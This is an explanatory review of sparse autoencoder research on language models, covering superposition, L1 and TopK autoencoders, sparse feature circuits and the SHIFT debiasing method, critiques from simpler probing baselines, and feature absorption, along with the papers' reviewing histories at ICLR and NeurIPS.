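Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. A layer with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions. A model with more than d features can still give each its own direction if the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so this works only when few features are active at once.

Take two dimensions and three features, with directions 120° apart:

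f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first and second features are both active with strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel out and every dot product is zero.

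### The L1 autoencoder

Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. For a vector x from the stream, their autoencoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Each row of the matrix M is one direction fᵢ, and cᵢ is the strength of the corresponding latent. The same matrix encodes and decodes, which halves the memory it needs and leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to a latent. Training minimises

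L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant α that the researchers choose.

The toy example shows why reconstruction alone isn't enough. Its three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) produce exactly the same vector. Neither has any reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favours the sparse answer. The penalty also biases the strengths downwards. With α = 0.2, the loss for the one active latent is (2 − c)² + 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1.9 instead of 2. Some later designs are meant to remove this bias. Cunningham's team also fixed the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

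Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can only check whether the method finds true features on artificial data, where they are known. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) packed 512 features into 256 dimensions and recovered them almost perfectly, but only for a middle range of α and with enough latents.

### In what sense the paper was first

The idea behind the paper goes back at least to the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse dictionary learning, the general technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the residual stream of a language model. They interpreted each dictionary element by inspecting the text that most activated it, and published the work at a workshop. In a December 2022 forum report, Lee Sharkey,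 later one of Cunningham's co-authors, and two colleagues described testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data.

The ICLR 2024 paper seems to be the first in the main track of ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML to train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations. Earlier work had already broken such activations into sparse parts. Anthropic's better-known *Towards Monosemanticity* came out in the same year but never appeared in a main track.

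### Scores from a language model

The main comparison used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model from the research group EleutherAI with 512 dimensions in its residual stream. The dictionaries had twice as many latents. To score them, Cunningham and colleagues adapted a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons:

1. Record how strongly a latent activates on each token of 50,000 short fragments of web text.
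2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain what the latent responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 that explanation and ask it to predict the latent's activations on five other high-activation fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

These are the first five latents from layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order:

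| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average is about 0.31, and one explanation was worse than useless for prediction, so "highly interpretable" in the title is best read as a comparison with other methods. The researchers compared their latents with individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds components that are as statistically independent as possible.

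With 150 features per method, the autoencoder's latents scored far higher than the baselines in the early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and only slightly better than the baselines in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, and that their effects on the output may explain them better than the text that activates them, which is all the scoring procedure uses.

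They ran sensible checks on the comparison. When they scored latents on random fragments alone, all the scores fell, but the autoencoder still did best. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions as the autoencoder removed only a small part of the difference. ICA was at a disadvantage because it was so slow that they fitted it to about 4 million activations, compared with 10 to 50 million for the autoencoders.

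Two results in the appendices complicate the larger claim about superposition. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A high interpretability score therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has separated more features than there are dimensions. The researchers also varied α and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, with no sharp bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that an activation space has no single correct sparse decomposition.

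The method worked less well on MLP activations. It produced many dead latents, which never activated on any of the text. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

### Restoring the right name

For a causal test, Cunningham and colleagues returned to the IOI task with the larger Pythia-410M. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt and restored a chosen set F of latents at layer 12 to their values on the original prompt:

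x′ = x̄ + Σ (cⱼ − c̄ⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the latents j in F

The bars mark values from the corrupted prompt. The researchers used a variant of ACDC to shrink F one latent at a time.

The sparser dictionaries needed far fewer latents to restore much of the original behaviour, and the researchers concluded that their latents located that behaviour more precisely than PCA's directions. They call the number needed "very small" but don't state it in the text or say what those latents represent. The drawback of sparsity was that even restoring every latent left the output noticeably different from the original, because whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stayed corrupted. PCA avoids this problem because a full set of its directions reconstructs the activations exactly.

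The researchers also examined a few latents by hand. One activates mainly on apostrophes, and removing it mostly lowers the score of "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other latents activate on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" or "don't", so the dictionary has different latents for the same character in different contexts. These examples are convincing, but the researchers selected them, so they are little evidence of what a typical latent is like.

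The most serious limitation is how much the reconstruction loses. When the researchers replaced layer 2's activations with the autoencoder's version, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so the substitution made its predictions much less certain. This loss is a problem for "enumerative safety", an ambition the researchers mention of ruling out dangerous behaviour by listing every feature a model uses, because the list would omit any feature in the missing part of the activations.

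### From a forum to a poster

Cunningham and colleagues posted the preprint on 15 September 2023 and revised it on 19 September and 4 October. Their forum announcement gave the title as "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models", whereas the paper's title has "Features" in place of "Directions". "Directions" is the safer word, because a sparse autoencoder produces directions whatever data it receives, while "features" suggests units that the model itself uses. The paper distinguishes the network's unknown features from the "dictionary features" that approximate them, but its title doesn't. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, had made the title of their ROME paper more modest by replacing "Knowledge" with "Associations".

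Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on attributing model behaviour. The workshop abstract leaves out the IOI experiment, which the October preprint's abstract mentions. ICLR released its reviews in November, so they didn't prompt that addition.

An alternative manuscript includes another experiment, which tests erasing a concept from the model. Removing the relevant latents disturbed the model's output on ordinary text less than two existing erasure methods did. This version is probably earlier, since neither the October abstract nor the ICLR one mentions the experiment. If so, the team dropped a comparison in which its method had done well against methods designed for erasure.

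Huben and colleagues then presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2024. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) is the same work as the 2023 preprint, but the proceedings list Robert Huben first, while the preprint lists him fourth of five authors.

The abstract in the proceedings has the same wording as the October preprint's. It still ends with the paper's boldest claim, that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models" with a scalable method, although the experiments covered models of 70 million and 410 million parameters and the reconstructions were poor. A year earlier, ICLR's chairs had asked for the IOI paper's claims to be justified or toned down. The body of this paper may still have changed, as happened with ROME, whose limitations section grew while its abstract stayed almost the same.

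### Autoencoders trained on random networks

All the baselines in the ICLR paper were other ways of dividing up the same trained model. They show that a sparse autoencoder gives more explainable units than PCA does. They don't show that those units reflect anything the model learned, and that requires a comparison with a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues made that comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, training autoencoders on five variants:

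| Variant | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Replaced every weight with random noise of matching mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, but kept the trained vectors for tokens |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave a token new random noise as its vector each time it occurred |

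The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations of them. They then gave the same model text with certain tokens marked and had it judge whether the marks fitted each explanation. The trained and randomised models got similar scores, both far from the control, which the researchers had expected to perform at chance. The usual reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. On Pythia-160M, the pattern held for dictionaries from 16 to 128 times as large as the residual stream.

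The control helps explain the result because it removes the consistent vector that a random network still gives each token. With that consistency, an autoencoder can learn a latent for "the" or for words beginning with "W", and another language model can describe that latent easily. Heap and colleagues also show that random layers can preserve superposition already present in their input. If x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of features and D packs them into fewer dimensions, multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = WDz + noise. The sparse features are the same, but their directions are now given by WD. In toy experiments, random MLPs also made some inputs look sparser, so Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in transformers.

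Heap's team did not replicate the ICLR paper, since they used much larger dictionaries, a different scoring task and a newer type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active. Their results still weaken the ICLR paper's evidence from automated scores. The autoencoder's advantage on those scores was greatest in the early layers, where one would expect many latents to follow individual tokens.

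Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to another measurement by Heap and colleagues, of how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as would be expected if later latents represent more abstract things. In randomised models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens even in later layers. So the autoencoders captured a difference between the two kinds of model that the automated scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues accept that the scores may not measure abstractness, and recommend randomised models as a standard control.

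ICLR's reviewers could have asked for this control in 2023. Conmy and colleagues had already tested whether circuit-finding methods would still "find" a circuit in a model with scrambled weights, and Cunningham's team cited their paper and thanked Conmy for advice. The IOI experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because a random network can't do the task and has no correct behaviour to restore.

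Other researchers had begun to look for tests of that kind before Heap's result. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) called the lack of good performance metrics a major bottleneck and criticised earlier work for relying on unsupervised proxies. It proposed measuring whether switching off selected latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. This test resembles the erasure experiment that Cunningham and colleagues seem to have dropped.

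## Two sparse autoencoder papers chosen as orals at ICLR 2025

ICLR 2025 chose two papers on sparse autoencoders as orals, the conference's highest tier, a year after Cunningham's paper appeared there as a poster. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI trained very large autoencoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) uses autoencoders to build circuits and to correct a biased classifier. ICLR's programme lists the first in an oral session on 24 April 2025 and the second in another on 25 April. ICLR's fact sheet (2025) lists 213 orals out of 11,603 submissions, or fewer than one in fifty.

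### TopK instead of the L1 penalty

Cunningham's team had kept latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which also pulls the strength of every active latent below its best value. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and limited the number of active latents directly. For an activation vector x, their autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

where W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder matrices and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If four latents would have strengths of 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2, and k is 2, only the first and last stay on. The main training loss is then just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

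Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder in a 2013 paper. Gao and colleagues found that with 32,768 latents it reconstructed activations better than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and about as well as the newer gated autoencoder. Its advantage over the L1 design grew with the number of latents.

They also checked whether TopK had removed the shrinkage. They fixed which latents were active on each input and let an optimiser adjust only the strengths. In the L1 autoencoders the strengths tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them, but the TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. The adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage can't be the whole reason for TopK's advantage.

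TopK is also easier to use, because a researcher can choose the sparsity instead of guessing a penalty and seeing what sparsity results. But it gives every token exactly k latents, however much there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

### Dead latents and scaling laws

Dead latents, already a problem for Cunningham's team on MLP activations, become more common as autoencoders grow. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

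They made two changes. At the start of training they set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent reads from and writes to the same direction. They also added a second term to the loss. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't activated for about 10 million tokens. The dead latents with the largest responses, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction ê of the error e = x − x̂ that the live ones leave behind, and training minimises

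‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

A dead latent therefore still gets a training signal and can become active again by capturing something the other latents don't. The extra term increased computation by about 10%.

With dead latents under control, the error fell smoothly as the autoencoders grew. Gao and colleagues expressed it as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. For GPT-4, with n latents of which k are active, their fitted formula is approximately

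L(n, k) = 0.61 k^0.26 n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 k^−0.085

With k = 32, this gives an error of 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.42 for 131,072. The second term contributes 0.20 in both cases, and adding latents never reduces it. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that this method can't model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) later studied one candidate, features that occupy several dimensions, and found that they can affect how autoencoders scale.

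### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and had to split it 512 ways across their hardware. Only 7% of its latents were dead.

The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares using its reconstruction with replacing the activations with zeros. Zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to predict text equally well. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Chan had the same worry about percentages in circuit research.

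### Four measures of quality

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own latent, and would reveal no structure at all. They therefore measured quality in four ways, mostly on GPT-2 small:

| Measure | Procedure |
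|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Substitute the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text |
| Probe loss | For 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, find the single latent that best predicts the answer |
| Explainability | Describe a latent by simple text patterns, then check how well they predict when it activates |
| Ablation sparsity | Remove one latent and estimate what share of the output scores changes |

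The explainability test addresses a weakness in the automated scores that Cunningham's team had used. Those scores mostly reward recall (whether an explanation covers the cases where the latent is active) and give too little weight to precision (whether it excludes the others). For example, one latent activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored well. Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used short word patterns with gaps. When they ran GPT-2 small with latent strengths predicted from these patterns alone, in the best case it predicted text better than a model that uses only the previous token, though most of what the autoencoder captured remained unexplained.

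To measure ablation sparsity, they put the changes in all the output scores over 16 tokens into one vector v and computed (‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)², an effective number of affected scores. If two of four scores change by 1 and the others don't change, the result is 2²/2 = 2, or half of the scores. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores, while removing one dimension of the residual stream affected about 60%.

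The measures generally improved with more latents. Raising k made latents harder to explain but improved probe loss and ablation sparsity until k approached 768, the dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that many activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

### A 3 among the 10s

Alice Rigg recorded ratings of 3, 10, 8, 8 and 10 for the paper by Gao and colleagues in a public spreadsheet, a mean of 7.8. The final ratings were 3, 8, 10, 10 and 10, so one reviewer apparently moved from 8 to 10, while the 3 never changed. This was unusual, because in the rebuttal data that Kargaran's team analysed, a low starting score and high scores from other reviewers were both associated with a rise. The area chair and programme chairs evidently didn't treat the 3 as an obstacle to an oral.

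The objection can't be identified from the numbers. It could have been that the central technique was more than ten years old, or that nobody outside OpenAI could examine the main demonstration, but these are guesses.

The submission was also easy to trace to OpenAI, although it was formally anonymous. Gao and colleagues had posted a preprint in June 2024, and few people outside the company could have trained anything on GPT-4's activations. Rigg marked the paper's authors as already known. Reviewers may have known too, and OpenAI's name could have made them more or less favorable.

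The paper by Marks and colleagues finished with four 8s, but reviewers disagreed about the other paper. Both scored far above the average ICLR 2025 submission, which had a 5.14 after discussion.

### Latents as the nodes of a circuit

In the IOI circuit, the nodes were attention heads, which can each do several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues replaced them with latents. They trained autoencoders for every part of Pythia-70M and used Google DeepMind's published ones for Gemma-2-2B. They then rewrote each activation vector in the language model as

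x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a latent's direction, each f is its strength, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because ε makes up the difference exactly, this rewriting doesn't change the model's behaviour. Every f and every ε becomes a node that a researcher can patch. Cunningham's IOI experiment had lacked such a term.

Pythia-70M has roughly 600,000 latents at each token position under this scheme, far too many to patch one by one as ACDC does with edges. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients. Attribution patching uses only the slope of the output metric at a latent's original strength, so it works badly where the slope changes. If the metric is max(0, a − 1) and patching raises a latent's strength a from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

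They found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. So they used integrated gradients, which average the slope at ten points between the two strengths. In the example, the slope is 1 at seven of those points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimated effect is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. They kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, then did the same for edges.

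"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its method mainly on subject-verb agreement, using phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". In circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits built from neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half.

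These counts somewhat overstate the latents' advantage, because an error node is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. The researchers also excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation, because its nodes mostly respond to specific words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

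"Sparse Feature Circuits" looks more closely at a smaller Pythia circuit of 86 nodes. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause after the subject begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. The mechanism is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it recovered about a fifth of the model's performance.

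Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of behaviours to study. They clustered a large body of text by how Pythia-70M predicts it and computed a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. In one cluster, the model continues numbered sequences such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". Its circuit contained some latents for succession in general and others for finding an earlier occurrence of the word and copying the number that followed it, so what looked like one behaviour had at least two mechanisms. The paper left the evaluation of these circuits as an open problem.

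Later results cast doubt on the comparison with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits with neurons alone. The two results may be compatible, since Marks and colleagues count any single dimension of an activation vector as a neuron, including dimensions of the residual stream. But researchers may not need an autoencoder to find a small circuit. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a follow-up project, also describes a new way to select latents, a learned on-off mask that worked much better than thresholds on gradient estimates.

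### SHIFT

The application that Marks and colleagues offered was SHIFT, a way to stop a classifier from using a cue its designers didn't intend. They used short professional biographies and trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The usual remedies need some labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and SHIFT doesn't:

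1. Find the circuit of latents behind the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person look at each latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

The fourth step can restore accuracy without bringing the bias back, because the gender latents stay off. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents in Pythia's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. These are the accuracies in percent, where about 50 for gender means that the classifier's answers no longer reveal it:

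| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
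| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Best neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Without retraining, it did worse on Gemma than the concept bottleneck, a rival method that classifies text by its similarity to a set of concepts. The neuron baseline did badly even though it used labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT didn't have, to choose which neurons to remove.

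The contribution of human judgement is harder to isolate. The person discarded more than four-fifths of each circuit, so finding the circuit may account for most of the effect. Removing random latents is a weak control for this, since it barely changed the results and so can't have removed many latents from the circuit. Removing latents chosen with the help of balanced labels worked no better than removing the person's choices on Pythia and somewhat better on Gemma, which suggests the person chose sensibly.

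### What outsiders could check

ICLR evidently rewarded two different approaches. Gao and colleagues presented a method for training sparse autoencoders, measurements, and a demonstration on GPT-4. Marks and colleagues worked with much smaller models but showed a practical use for latents, much as Meng and colleagues had used an editing method to support their account of factual recall.

The two papers differ more in how much of them other researchers can check. OpenAI released code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents. It did not release GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can repeat the 16-million-latent run or intervene on those latents. Gao and colleagues also reported the compute they used as fractions of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Even so, Google used a variant of Gao's software for sparse calculations in *Gemma Scope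 2* (2025), a collection of autoencoders.

Marks and colleagues used only models with public weights and released their code, data and autoencoders. This let other researchers test SHIFT, and they found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. On the forum LessWrong, Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and said he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He maintained that the argument for SHIFT still holds, because few other methods can attempt the problem without labels that isolate the unwanted cue.

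### Competition from simple methods

Marks was responding to a 2025 Google DeepMind report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Conmy and Nanda. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from those in the training data. They compared probes that used autoencoder latents with linear probes, which learn a single direction in the model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The linear probes did better, and they also need very little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

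Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on only a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder might not help a probe generalise. He thought a fairer test would let a person approve or reject latents, as in SHIFT. Another commenter pointed out that latents lose some of the information in the activations, which puts probes that use them at a disadvantage.

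A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed efforts, including attempts to make models unlearn information, and that the successes so far seemed niche and contrived. The team member added that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. Marks conceded that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features should now think less of sparse autoencoders. He had been treating them as an elaborate kind of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and he thought even approximate explanations could be useful.

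Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions over a wider set of probing tasks in their ICML 2025 paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Simple methods without autoencoders did about as well at finding spurious correlations, the kind of cue SHIFT removes, although sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising for this. The team also wrote, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that better reconstruction may not carry over to tasks people care about. That limits the practical importance of TopK's lead over the L1 design, though Gao and colleagues had already warned that reconstruction was not the goal. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

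*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that also appeared at ICML, compares methods for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. The goal is to make the model bring a chosen concept into its answers. As with classification, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

In what they call a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues had not chosen or labelled the latents well. When they used their own supervised procedure to choose and label latents, autoencoders came close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning and one of the benchmark's reference methods. This suggests that the autoencoders already contained useful directions. But relying on supervision gives up part of the appeal of autoencoders, which was that they find concepts without it. Coming close to LoRA is also a weaker result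 than the full title's claim that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines".

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, confirmed that better scores on the usual proxy measures don't reliably bring better practical performance. The Matryoshka autoencoder, for example, did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts. One of the tests, Spurious Correlation Removal, is built on the same idea as SHIFT. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (ICML 2026), Chanin checked the tests by repeating them with different random seeds, applying them to artificial autoencoders of known quality, and following autoencoders through training. Spurious Correlation Removal failed more than one of these checks at its standard settings, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using it to evaluate autoencoders. This makes SHIFT a poor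 basis for deciding which autoencoder is better, though it doesn't undermine SHIFT's results on the biographies.

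## Sparse autoencoder papers that divided reviewers at ICLR 2025

The paper by Marks and colleagues received four 8s, but reviewers disagreed sharply about several other submissions on sparse autoencoders that year. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), for example, received two 8s, a 6 and a 3. ICLR did not publish it, but NeurIPS selected it for an oral presentation later in 2025.

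### Rigg's list

These ratings come from the same public spreadsheet as the early ratings of Gao's paper. To compile it, Rigg searched the ICLR 2025 submissions for words such as "mechanistic", "interpretable", "feature" and "sparse", skimmed about 4,000 titles, and kept the ones that looked interesting. Rigg scored some papers up to 3 for how exciting they seemed and added often blunt comments, such as "probably bad" or "repost". According to the notes at the top, searches for "grokking", "manifold" and "explainability" were still to be done, and the first 120 or so rows are better than the rest. The list is therefore one researcher's incomplete selection of the year's interpretability submissions.

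The ratings are undated and, as with Gao's paper, some may differ from the final ones. The list also omits the reviewers' reasons, so a reviewer who gave a 3 may have distrusted the experiments or found the topic unimportant.

### Feature absorption

Suppose an autoencoder has a latent that responds to words beginning with S. In a larger autoencoder, it may split into one latent for capital S and another for lowercase s. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it does little harm because both latents are still easy to recognise. In absorption, which is worse, the latent for S still responds to most words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate latent for "short" now carries the information about its first letter.

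The cause is the pressure to use few latents. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation for "sun" contains p. The activation for "short" contains p + c, since "short" always begins with S. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty can represent both words perfectly in two ways:

| Word | Activation | Strengths with latents p and c | Penalty | Strengths with latents p and (p + c)/√2 | Penalty |
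|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | p | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| short | p + c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty and no reconstruction error, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce the gap if the first latent's strength is ReLU((p − c)·x), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Training with TopK instead of an L1 penalty still favours the second dictionary, because it needs only one active latent for "short" where the first needs two.

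Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, a small autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another was also present, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present, while the two independent features were unaffected. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy.

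"A is for Absorption" used the first letter of a word for its main experiment because the correct answer is known for every input. It gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" before asking about a new word. It trained 26 linear probes, one per letter, to read the first letter from the model's activations, then looked for the latent that best matched each probe in the autoencoders Google DeepMind had published for the model.

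No autoencoder matched the probes. Latents in very sparse autoencoders tended to be right when they activated but missed many words, while those in less sparse ones caught more words but also activated on wrong ones. Researchers who look only at the text that activates a latent most strongly can easily overlook the missed words, because those words never appear there.

In one autoencoder, the latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". The latent for "short" had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity to the probe's direction, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Removing it impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing only the part of it that lay outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. This is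 strong evidence that the model was getting the letter from the latent for "short".

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter. It was higher for wider and sparser autoencoders.

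The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the main latent responds only weakly. Its thresholds were chosen by inspecting the data. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information to another position.

Absorption is a problem for anyone using a latent as a detector. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a forum post about follow-up work, gives the example of a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour but actually tracks deception "except not deception on Monday". Absorption also affects circuits like those of Marks and colleagues, since one concept may be spread across many latents.

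### From ICLR to NeurIPS

Chanin and colleagues posted the preprint on 22 September 2024 and a fourth version by 30 September. After the ICLR submission, ML Anthology's list of publications by co-author Hardik Bhatnagar shows the paper only at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. This is consistent with ICLR having rejected the paper or the authors having withdrawn it. NeurIPS scheduled the talk for 4 December 2025, in the session *Oral 4A Language Model 2*.

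In the September preprint, Chanin and colleagues asked how far sparse autoencoders find interpretable latents and how far sparsity and size affect the result. They presented absorption as their most important finding. By June 2025, they had made it the subject of the whole paper. In the new abstract, which matches the one on NeurIPS's page for *A is for Absorption*, they claim that optimising for sparsity causes absorption "whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy".

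They had also strengthened the evidence for that claim. The September preprint goes straight from background to the experiments on Gemma-2-2B, and calls absorption "likely a logical consequence" of training for sparsity. The June version adds a section on the artificial features before the experiments. The researchers also trained their own autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption with both L1 and TopK designs.

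The June version is less open to the objections that one model and one collection of autoencoders can't support a general conclusion and that the cause is unproven. ICLR's reviewers may have raised either objection, but the changes don't show that they did.

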